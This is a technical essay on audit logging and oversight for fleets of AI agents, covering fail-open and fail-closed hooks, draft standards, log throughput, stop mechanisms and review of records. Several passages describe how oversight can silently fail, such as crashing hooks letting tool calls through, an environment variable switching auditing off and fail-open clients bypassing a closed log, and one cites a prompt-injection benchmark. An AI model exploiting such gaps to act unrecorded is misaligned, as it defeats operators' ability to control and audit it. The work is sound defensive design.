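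Many agent frameworks let developers attach their own code, called a hook, to tool calls. According to *Secure Agents*, Claude Code calls this a PreToolUse hook and OpenAI's Agents SDK calls it a tool guardrail. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* describes custom scripts that audit tool use and block operations before they run. The newsletter Resilient Cyber explains that hooks before a call can block it, while hooks after a call typically handle logging. A team that logs only after the call writes its audit record too late for audit-before-execute. The earlier hook would have to store the record and wait for the flush before letting the call through.

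A hook can also crash. In 2025, a Claude Code hook blocked a call by exiting with error code 2, and most other error codes let the call continue. A hook that crashed because the disk was full would therefore usually have let the call through, even if its author had written it to refuse unrecorded calls.

A small wrapper can reduce this risk by catching every error and returning the blocking code. It also needs its own time limit, shorter than the framework's, so that a hung disk blocks the action. Before relying on a hook, a team should make it crash, hang and run out of disk space, and check each time whether the tool still runs. The behaviour may differ between frameworks and can change with an update.

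A proxy that is the only route to the tool is more reliable, because if it crashes, calls cannot reach the tool. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes such a design, in which tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. The system is still being built and has no measurements yet.

### Who chooses

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) assigns policy to the operator, the organisation that configures the agent and takes responsibility for running it. In practice, the setting that controls what happens during an outage can be in several places, and the person who changes it may not be the person responsible for the refund.

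In Oathpost, each role has a fail mode. The client library gets it from the decision point and keeps a copy to use when the decision point is unreachable. A role's fail mode can be stricter than its organisation's default but not looser. The shipped default is fail-open with a gap marker, although the documentation recommends fail-closed for every role that enforces policy.

A role set to "enforce" still lets calls run during an outage unless the operator also sets the fail mode to closed. An operator who has seen the role block forbidden calls may reasonably assume that it will keep blocking them. A safer default would make enforcing roles fail closed unless somebody chooses otherwise.

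In Solace's product, an environment variable overrides the configuration file. The variable can turn auditing off even when the file turns it on, so an auditor needs to check the running system.

Racioppi puts a related choice into a signed document called a mandate. For each tool, the person delegating authority decides whether matching calls run automatically, need human confirmation or are forbidden. An agent can pass on its authority to another agent but can't relax "confirm" to "automatic". The signature shows who decided that a kind of action could run unattended. A mandate could also specify whether an action goes ahead when its record can't be written, so whoever accepts the risk of an unrecorded payment would have to sign for it.

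### Shaw's test of both fail modes

Shaw tested Oathpost's client library to see whether applications obeyed these settings. Eight threads called a wrapped tool for 60 seconds, aiming for 20 calls a second in total. Four threads used an enforcing, fail-closed role and four used an observing, fail-open one. Shaw killed one component after 20 seconds and restarted it 20 seconds later. The tool logged each run, so Shaw could compare the actual runs with the audit records and gap markers.

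| Component killed | Fail mode | Calls | Ran with a decision record | Ran with a gap marker | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Closed | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Open | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | Closed | 2,183 | 1,984 | 0 | 199 |
| PostgreSQL | Open | 1,888 | 1,826 | 62 | 0 |
| Decision point | Closed | 1,857 | 1,797 | 0 | 60 |
| Decision point | Open | 1,770 | 1,729 | 41 | 0 |
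| Redis | Closed | 2,123 | 2,018 | 0 | 105 |
| Redis | Open | 1,989 | 1,989 | 65 | 0 |

Each row totals five runs, and none of the 17,810 calls violated its fail mode. The 65 calls with gap markers in the last row are the ones that also left a decision record.

The agents slowed down even when they failed open. With PostgreSQL killed, the fail-open threads made 1,888 calls instead of 3,000, a drop of 37% (calculated). The fail-closed threads made 27% fewer. Each client probably spent much of the outage waiting for answers and retrying before it applied its fail mode. A client that cached a recent failure could skip some of that waiting, but a fail-open client would then run more calls unchecked.

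The test covered only three faults, and Shaw never crashed the client. If the client's machine fails just after a fail-open call, the gap marker survives only if that machine's disk does. The enforcing role also made only calls that the policy allowed, so Shaw did not test whether a forbidden call stays blocked during a fault. It very likely would, because the fail-closed client refuses every call that lacks an ALLOW.

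### The case for letting the agent continue

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, takes the opposite view from Shaw. NovaFabric records an agent's run so that others can later verify and replay it, but under its design rules, recording must never stall the agent or make it fail. If its collector is unreachable or its local storage is full, it drops or summarises events under a stated policy, and the record of that run counts as partial.

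One argument for letting an agent act without a record is availability. If a fail-closed agent depends on an audit database that works 99.9% of the time, it could lose almost nine hours a year to database outages (calculated). An enforcing role in Oathpost also needs the decision point, Open Policy Agent and Redis. If each of the four worked 99.9% of the time and failed independently, the agent would lose about 35 hours a year (calculated). For a hospital or a power company, that downtime could be worse than a few gaps in the log.

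NovaFabric's own measurements also support the decision not to make agents wait for its central collection service. In an experiment with 314 machines in ten regions, the service lost nothing but accepted only 61.6 uploads a second, with a p99 latency of 26.8 seconds. An agent with Oathpost's two-second deadline would have given up on many of those uploads. Each upload carries evidence about a run, so these times aren't comparable with those for a single audit record.

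Safety can also reduce throughput when nothing has failed. Shaw reports that the full version of Xu's agent system, which does not finish an action without its evidence, reached about a seventh of the throughput of the fail-open version.

The main reply is Arslan's point about logging after the action, that gaps appear just when somebody needs the log. A system that refuses a refund can usually issue it an hour later, but nobody can reconstruct an approval that never happened.

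The availability figures also assume a single log. An organisation could recover much of the missing availability without giving up the record by letting either of two independent logs accept it. If each log worked 99.9% of the time, both would be down together for only about 32 seconds a year (calculated), though any fault they shared would increase that downtime. An auditor would also have to combine two chains.

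NovaFabric already appends events to storage on the agent's own machine and signs them later. If it also flushed the event to disk before a risky action, the agent would depend on a local disk instead of the collector. The record could still be lost with the machine, but a collector outage would no longer force a choice between stopping the agent and losing the evidence.

### What the draft standards ask for

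The August revision of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, requires systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act to write a record before any action that changes something outside the system, moves money or hands work to another agent. A second record then gives the outcome. All systems must also write the record first when they log a decision to refuse an action or refer it to a human. Sharif's reason is that a log written afterwards can't prove that a policy check took place before the action.

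The draft is less strict about storage. It requires the record to be written before the action but doesn't mention flushing it. It also lets agents that take more than 1,000 actions a second batch their records and compute hashes asynchronously, as long as the chain stays in order. It doesn't specify whether an action may run before its batch is stored, so an implementer could follow it and still lose the records of completed payments in a power cut. The draft should require the record to be durable before the action and state which failures it must survive.

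After a crash, the agent has to add an error record that documents the gap. It can report the crash, but if the last records were lost, it may be unable to report how many there were or what approvals they contained. According to Shaw, a November revision of the draft adds signed statements that a log is complete. These statements are useful because they identify who vouches for the log, but according to another draft that Shaw cites, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

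Several other drafts also put the decision before the action. Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, defines a record that exists before the system sends the action to a model, tool or service. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (2026) requires enforcement points to refuse high-risk actions when uncertain, and has a separate mode that observes without blocking. By contrast, Shaw cites a November draft saying that hooks which only observe should generally fail open.

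These positions are more compatible than they appear. A hook that only observes has no authority to approve a refund, so it makes little sense for its failure to block one. The problem is using its log as proof that an action didn't happen. NovaFabric avoids promising such proof by marking incomplete runs as partial. An organisation that wants to rely on the log this way needs a recorder that can stop the action when it can't write the record, whatever the product calls it.

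Shaw describes an authorization layer that refuses calls when it can't decide whether to allow them, but writes its audit record only after returning the decision. The term "fail-closed" on a product page may therefore apply only to the authorization decision, not to the audit log.

### Choosing by risk

A system can treat some actions differently from others. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) applies this idea to the audit log of an ordinary computer. It sends the log over USB to a separate device to protect it from an intruder who takes over the machine. Waiting for the device at every event would be too slow, because modern machines can produce hundreds of thousands of log entries a second, while one test machine could send only about 12,000 small blocks a second over USB 3.0 when it sent them individually.

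HardLog therefore separates critical events from the rest:

- Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing a user's permissions, the computer waits until the device holds every log entry so far.
- Other events, such as reading a file or sending network data, run immediately. Their entries reach the device within 15 ms.

This slowed the computer by an average of 6.3% across programs such as Firefox, SQLite and 7-Zip. The audit systems that Ahmad and colleagues wanted to improve on waited tens of seconds before sending a batch.

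Agents could use the same division. Before issuing a refund, the system would flush the refund's intent record and all earlier records, including the one for the customer lookup that led to the refund. The lookup itself could run without waiting for a flush. If the log is written in order, flushing the refund's record also flushes the earlier ones.

Agents need the exception less. HardLog skips the wait because its event rate is very high, but a flush adds little delay to an agent that calls a model between steps. Classifying agents' actions is more useful for deciding which ones may run during an outage.

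Tracekit, an audit system for agents that Ghosh published in 2026, treats tools differently by class when a record cannot be written. According to Shaw, it blocks tools in the closed class while the component that signs the records is unreachable. Tools in the open class keep running, and the signer later writes a signed record of the gap. A company could keep its product search running during an outage while blocking refunds.

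#### When the classification is wrong

Ahmad and colleagues considered what happens if an event they had classed as harmless turns out to be dangerous, such as a file read that runs an intruder's code through a flaw in the operating system. HardLog doesn't wait for a read to be logged, so it could lose the newest entries, but the 15 ms limit keeps the loss small.

The same limit would help with a misclassified tool. Suppose a tool marked low-risk actually issues ten refunds a second. If its records are never more than 15 ms behind, a crash loses at most 0.15 of a record on average. If the system drops its records throughout a 20-second outage, it loses 200 (both figures are calculated). So a low-risk class should have a maximum delay, and the system should refuse further calls once it can't meet that limit. Otherwise, a class that was only allowed to write its records late can end up not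 writing them at all, without anyone having decided to allow it.

Even in 15 ms, an agent can send an email that nobody can take back. The limit reduces how many actions lack a record, but it doesn't guarantee that any given action is recorded first.

Classifying calls by tool name alone is also too coarse. One refund tool can pay out 5 dollars or 5,000, and a database tool can read a product list or a medical file. Racioppi's mandates can restrict a tool's parameters, so a company could approve small refunds automatically and require confirmation for large ones. The same conditions could determine which calls to block when the record cannot be written. But the classification then depends on the recorded amount being correct, and in Arslan's loan experiment it was wrong by a factor of ten.

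An audit system needs a default for new tools, and it could treat every unclassified tool as critical. Existing designs have similar rules. In Mandato, the system refuses any tool that no mandate covers, and an IETF draft requires its enforcement point to refuse network requests to any destination that the configuration doesn't name. If a harmless tool is wrongly classed as critical, its calls wait a few milliseconds for a flush and fail during an outage, which users will probably notice and report. A dangerous tool wrongly placed in the open class works normally, so nobody has a reason to check it until a record is missing.

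Blocking an action because the log is full could do more harm than running it without a record, for example when an agent needs to freeze a stolen bank card or shut down an overheating machine. High risk alone is therefore not enough reason to fail closed. The operator has to compare the harm of an unrecorded action with the harm of a refused one. For an emergency stop, it is probably better to let the action run and use a flushed gap marker in place of the record.

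## Overseeing many agents through the same records

A company that runs hundreds of agents will often have them write to the same log. The agents then share the log's throughput limit and outages, and people can use the log to follow or stop all of them.

### How many agents a log can serve

Suppose each agent acts once every *T* seconds and each action needs *k* records. A log that accepts *R* records a second can serve

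$$N = \frac{R \times T}{k}$$

agents. Oathpost writes one record per decision, and one tenant sustained 58.5 decisions a second. That is enough for 585 agents that act every 10 seconds, or 117 that act every 2 seconds (calculated). If the same chain also held an outcome record for each action, it could serve only half as many.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. The average request took 4.3 minutes and 10.8 tool calls, which works out to one call every 24 seconds, but a few very slow calls raise that average. In a median step, the model worked for 4.9 seconds and the tool for 0.1, so an agent going through such steps would act about every 5 seconds.

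| Log | Records per second | Agents acting every 2 s | Every 10 s | Every 24 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oathpost, one tenant | 58.5 (measured) | 117 | 585 | 1,404 |
| Beshane's prototype, one flush per record | 243 (measured) | 486 | 2,430 | 5,832 |
| The same prototype with batches of 64 | 10,000 (calculated) | 20,000 | 100,000 | 240,000 |

All the agent counts are for one record per action. The last two rows use the highest possible rates, so a system with tolerable delays would serve fewer agents.

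These figures are for busy agents. In *TraceLab*, sessions spent 92.3% of their time waiting for a person. On average, a session made 101.4 tool calls over 8.2 hours, so 58.5 decisions a second would cover about 17,000 open sessions (calculated).

Few companies have published figures for a whole fleet. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes how a swarm of agents at Cursor, a coding-tool company, wrote an experimental web browser, making 10 million tool calls in a week, an average of 16.5 a second (calculated). Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, reports that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with around 300 on each machine. A single Oathpost chain could have kept up with the average, with its lock busy about 21% of the time (calculated). But if each of the 2,000 agents had acted once every 24 seconds, they would have needed 83 decisions a second (calculated),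 more than the 77 appends a second that one chain could manage.

Requests can also arrive in bursts that the average rate doesn't show. When agents act independently, the number of requests per second typically varies by about 8 either side of 58.5 (calculated). A shared trigger, such as a job scheduled for nine o'clock, can cause a much larger burst. If 585 agents sent a request at the same moment and all the requests queued, the last would wait 7.6 seconds for Oathpost's lock (calculated), far beyond the client's two-second deadline. Oathpost would instead admit 64 of them and reject the other 521. With group commit, Beshane's prototype could append and flush all 585 records in about 26 ms (calculated). A fleet may therefore need group commit to handle bursts long before its average rate requires it.

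### One chain or many

A company can also split the records among several chains. The throughput figures below come from Shaw's laptop.

| Arrangement | Throughput | Order it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global chain | 77 records a second for everyone | Between all records | One delayed record holds up every agent |
| One chain per tenant | 273.6 decisions a second over four tenants | Between records of the same tenant | No order between tenants |
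| One chain per agent | 215 records a second over 16 chains | Between one agent's own records | No order between agents, and many chains to check |

A global chain gives auditors the simplest evidence but creates a privacy problem. Oathpost computes each hash from the complete record, so an auditor checking one customer's records would also need to see every other customer's. In the Agent Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain covers only some basic details of each record, such as the tool's name, and a hash of its contents. An auditor can check that chain without reading the contents, but would still see the basic details.

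If each agent has its own chain, an agent that waits for each answer never queues behind another agent's record. LogAct gives each agent its own log, and Balakrishnan and colleagues leave the detailed rules for coordinating several agents to future work. Separate chains in the same database can still share flushes, so group commit remains possible. However, each chain can lose its newest records, so somebody has to keep a copy of every chain's latest hash elsewhere. For 585 agents, these hashes take up less than 19 KB (calculated).

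Keeping one chain per task is a useful compromise. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes a signed chain that covers several agents and the sub-agents they start. Each entry names the agent that acted and the top-level agent it worked for, and starting a sub-agent adds an entry naming that sub-agent. An auditor can then reconstruct which agent started which, and the order in which they acted. But a large task is still limited to the throughput of a single chain.

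### A payment and its review

Suppose a company requires a reviewing agent to approve every refund before a paying agent sends it. Each agent has its own chain. Record 88 in the reviewer's chain approves refund 7731, for 450 dollars, and record 212 in the payer's chain allows the payment. The payment went out 200 ms before the reviewer approved it, but both chains still verify, and each agent had permission for its own action.

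Neither chain shows this, because 88 and 212 come from different sequences. Timestamps would show it only if the two machines' clocks agreed to well within 200 ms. A global chain would give the payment the lower number.

#### Periodic roots

The log can recover part of the order by taking the latest hash of every chain once a second, combining these hashes in a Merkle tree and signing the root. If one root covers the payment and only a later root covers the review, the payment came first, provided that the log read all the hashes at the same instant. If both records first appear under the same root, their order remains unknown. At 58.5 records a second, each root would cover about 58 new records, and the order of those in different chains would be unknown (calculated).

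The log can make this stricter by copying each root into the next record of every chain. Nobody can know a root before it exists, so a record that contains a root must be newer than everything under that root. Based on Beshane's measurements, building and signing a tree over 585 hashes would take about 0.6 ms (calculated).

A company can also anchor the roots, which means publishing them on a blockchain so that outsiders can check them. From 100 transactions on a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring once every 100 records costs 2.30 dollars per 100,000 records. At that price, one anchor a minute would cost about 3.30 dollars a day and one a second about 199 dollars a day (calculated), however many agents the anchors covered.

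The order of anchors is poor evidence of the order of events. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that their order can reflect batching, transaction fees or confirmation delays. An anchor proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the event may have happened well before then.

#### Causal links

A record can instead include the hash of the record it depends on. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the record of a delegated action identifies the agent that requested it and includes the hash of the request in that agent's log and the scope of the authority that agent passed on. For the refund, the payment's record would contain the hash of the review. Nobody can compute that hash until the review exists, so the link proves the order regardless of the timestamps.

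Links are also better than roots because the decision point can require them. It could reject any payment that doesn't link to a durable review, which would block the early payment.

But a link exists only where the software tracks the dependency. If one agent leaves a file in a shared folder and another reads it, their records may have nothing in common. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) aims to put events from different organisations into one fixed order without synchronised clocks. Every verifier would then agree on the order, but it could still reverse two unlinked events. Investigators sometimes have to reconstruct such connections afterwards, as METR and Redwood Research did for about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes. Greenblatt (2026) summarises that investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

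### When the log stops, every agent stops

A log that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in 30 days (calculated). If every agent uses that log and fails closed, the whole fleet halts for those 43 minutes. A fleet that normally takes 58.5 actions a second would have taken about 150,000 actions in that time (calculated).

Shared components other than the log can do this too. In Shaw's fault tests, 1,248 of the fail-closed role's 1,380 requests got no decision while PostgreSQL was down, and 1,359 of 1,380 got none while the policy engine was down.

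A failure domain is a group of things that one fault takes down together. Suppose the company splits its agents among four independent logs. Each agent still loses 43 minutes a month, but the outages rarely coincide, so usually no more than a quarter of the fleet halts at once. However, the four logs' outages would add up to nearly three hours a month (calculated), so operators would deal with more incidents.

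Separate chains don't create separate failure domains. Sixteen chains in one PostgreSQL database all stop when the database does. To fail independently, the groups would need their own databases, disks and policy engines, and preferably staggered software updates.

Which agents share a log also affects downtime. If the reviewing agent and the paying agent use different logs, a refund needs both logs to be working, so refunds stop for about 86 minutes a month instead of 43 (calculated). Agents that depend on each other should therefore share a failure domain. An agent and its stand-in should be in separate ones, so that a single failure doesn't stop both.

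#### Pressure to fail open

When an outage leaves hundreds of agents idle, somebody will probably suggest switching them all to fail-open. Lin describes how a team at Cursor loosened its checks under similar pressure, even without an outage. Its swarm originally had an integrator that hundreds of workers had to pass their code through, but the team removed it after it became a bottleneck. The team also stopped requiring every code change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could halt the whole swarm.

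That was sensible for an experimental browser, where another agent soon repaired the mistake, but mistakes in payments are harder to repair. If somebody switched the whole fleet to fail-open for a 43-minute outage, up to 150,000 actions could run without a recorded approval. It is safer to decide in advance which tools may continue, make any exception expire automatically, and record the exception somewhere that doesn't depend on the failed log.

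### Quotas and restarts

One agent stuck in a loop can use up a log's capacity. Oathpost's policies can refuse an agent that calls too often, but this doesn't protect the log, because each refusal also needs a record, which takes just as long to append. A quota therefore has to apply before the append. The decision point could reject the excess calls without recording each one, then write a single record of how many it rejected. This doesn't break audit-before-execute, since the rejected calls never run. The rejection must be distinct from an outage error, or a fail-open client would run the call anyway.

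Equal shares would give each of 117 agents one record every two seconds, but real agents' workloads are much less even. The median session in *TraceLab* made 25 tool calls, while the busiest 1% made at least 1,438 each. A better quota guarantees every agent a small minimum rate and lets busy agents borrow what the others aren't using.

Delay depends on the size of requests as well as their number. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured this in a service that converts text into numerical vectors for searching. A short query took 5.6 ms when the service was otherwise idle, but 200 ms when many long documents shared its queue. An audit log could have the same problem if some agents store whole documents in their records. To avoid this, the log could keep long contents elsewhere and put only their hashes in the chain, as long as the contents are durable before the action runs.

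When an outage ends, every waiting agent may retry at once, causing a burst of requests. If 585 agents each wait a random time of up to 30 seconds before retrying, they send about 20 requests a second (calculated), which one Oathpost chain can handle. Oathpost's client library varies its retry times but retries at most twice, so if an outage outlasts those retries, the software running the agents has to spread out the restart.

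### The log as a brake

Because every action needs a record first, an operator can halt a whole fleet by closing the log, without having to reach each agent. The operator may have no other controls. Lin told Willison that nobody could steer Cursor's swarm once it was running, only stop it.

Refusing to append, however, stops only agents that fail closed, because a fail-open client treats the refusal as an outage and proceeds. Keeping the log running and recording a DENY for every request is better, because a fail-open client in an enforcing role obeys a DENY and the log shows what the agents were trying to do.

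Oathpost lets operators switch off a single agent or tool, but it stores these switches in the same PostgreSQL database as the audit records. During a database outage, operators couldn't use the switches, and fail-open agents would run without checking them. A fleet therefore also needs a way to stop agents that doesn't depend on the database, such as cancelling their credentials at the payment provider.

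#### Actions already in flight

No brake on the log can recall an action that the decision point has already approved. The number of actions that escape a stop is roughly

$$n = r\,(t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{batch}} + t_{\text{run}})$$

where *r* is the number of actions approved per second and $t_{\text{stop}}$ is the time the stop order takes to reach the decision point. $t_{\text{batch}}$ is the time between the last check for a stop order and the release of the batch, and $t_{\text{run}}$ is how long an action runs on average. An order that takes 5 seconds to arrive lets through about 290 more actions at 58.5 a second (calculated).

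The table gives calculated values for the other two parts. It compares refunds that take 0.2 seconds with the average tool call in *TraceLab*, which took 16.8 seconds.

| Actions per second | Time per batch | Released after the stop | Already running, 0.2 s each | Already running, 16.8 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.5 | 13 ms (one record) | about 1 | 12 | 983 |
| 58.5 | 1 s | up to 59 | 12 | 983 |
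| 10,000 | 6.4 ms | 64 | 2,000 | 168,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 s | up to 10,000 | 2,000 | 168,000 |

Short batches add very few refunds to those already in progress, but one-second batches can add several times that number. The leader can prevent most of these extra refunds by checking again for a stop order after the flush, just before it replies, but this leaves more recorded approvals for actions that never ran.

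Zhu and colleagues found that half of tool calls finished within about 0.3 seconds, while the 4% that lasted over a minute made up 85% of all tool time. About 85% of the calls running at any moment therefore last over a minute (calculated), so a stop may need a way to cancel them.

Delegation can last even longer. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) measured calls in which an agent handed part of its task to a sub-agent, and in one set of tasks they averaged 322 to 916 seconds, depending on the model. The brake stops the sub-agent at its next action if each action needs a new record, but if the original approval covers everything it does, it can keep acting for a quarter of an hour.

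A designer can make more approvals recallable by having each one expire if the agent hasn't used it within, say, a second. An outbox also helps, because an operator can hold back anything the relay hasn't sent. The brake also has to cover retries. Oathpost answers a repeated request from its stored copy of the first decision, so a brake that blocked only new records could still let an old ALLOW through.

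### Recording and reviewing

An unread record makes an action traceable, because somebody can look it up later. But the action isn't supervised until a person or program checks the record and can act on it. Logs can store records much faster than people can read them.

The number of reviewers needed at any moment is the number of records per second multiplied by the seconds it takes to review each one. At 58.5 records per second and 10 seconds per record, that is 585 reviewers, or one per agent if each agent acts once every 10 seconds (calculated).

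Even if people reviewed whole requests instead of single tool calls, the fleet would still need about 455 reviewers at once (calculated), assuming each review takes 1.4 minutes. Developers in *TraceLab* typically took that long to send their next message after an agent finished, including the time to read, think and type.

People often don't review agents' work even when the records are excellent. Git, the system programmers use to track changes to code, links its records by hash like an audit chain. Amplifying (2026) counted 623,752 code contributions from Cursor's background agent that GitHub projects accepted over eight weeks. Only 7% had a review on GitHub before being accepted, and bots may have done some of those reviews. People may have checked code elsewhere, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor's users who no longer personally check the code rose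 from 10% to about 40% in a month.

#### What model reviewers cost

Models are fast and cheap enough to read every record. Suppose each record is 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text) and the reviewing model answers in 50 tokens. At the mid-2026 prices that Zhu and colleagues list, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would review a fleet's 5 million records a day for about 6,300 dollars. A larger model, Claude Opus, would cost about 31,600 dollars a day. Running the agents would cost around 470,000 dollars a day at *TraceLab*'s average of 9 cents per tool call. All three totals are calculated.

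But a single record may not be enough to judge an action. If the small model also had to reread a typical session's history of 119,000 tokens for each record, the cost would rise to about 66,000 dollars a day, even with the provider's discount for text it has already processed (calculated).

Cost is probably a smaller problem than accuracy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, in which the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Newer models may do much better, but valid records alone don't make the faulty step easy to find.

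Checking an action before it runs is easier than explaining a failure afterwards. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested LogAct's voters on a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's data is meant to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. With an older model and no voters, the attack succeeded in 48.2% of cases. A rule-based voter cut that to 1.4% but also blocked some legitimate work. Adding a model-based voter recovered most of that work, and the two together used 13% more tokens than running without voters. The result overstates how well the rules work, because a model wrote them after looking at runs of the same benchmark.

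#### Deciding what to read

Simple rules can check every record with almost no compute, for example by finding payments that don't link to a review. Models can then read the riskier records, and people can read a small selection of those.

Random samples are good for finding common faults. If one action in 10,000 goes wrong, the fleet makes about 500 mistakes a day, and a 1% sample would contain about five of them (calculated). But that sample has a 99% chance of missing a mistake that happens only once, so people should read every record of the most dangerous actions.

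An auditor also needs to know which records somebody has read. Brömme suggests that programs that check an audit log store their own reports as a separate stream of evidence. Human reviewers could do the same by writing an entry that names the reviewer, the records and the conclusion.

The decision point could then use those entries to limit how far the agents get ahead of their reviewers. Suppose 1% of the fleet's actions are high-risk and each takes a person 1.4 minutes to review. Keeping up would require 49 people. With only 40, the backlog would grow by nearly 400 records an hour and pass 1,000 in under three hours (calculated). If the decision point refused further high-risk actions once the backlog reached 1,000, the agents could carry out new ones only as fast as people reviewed the old ones.
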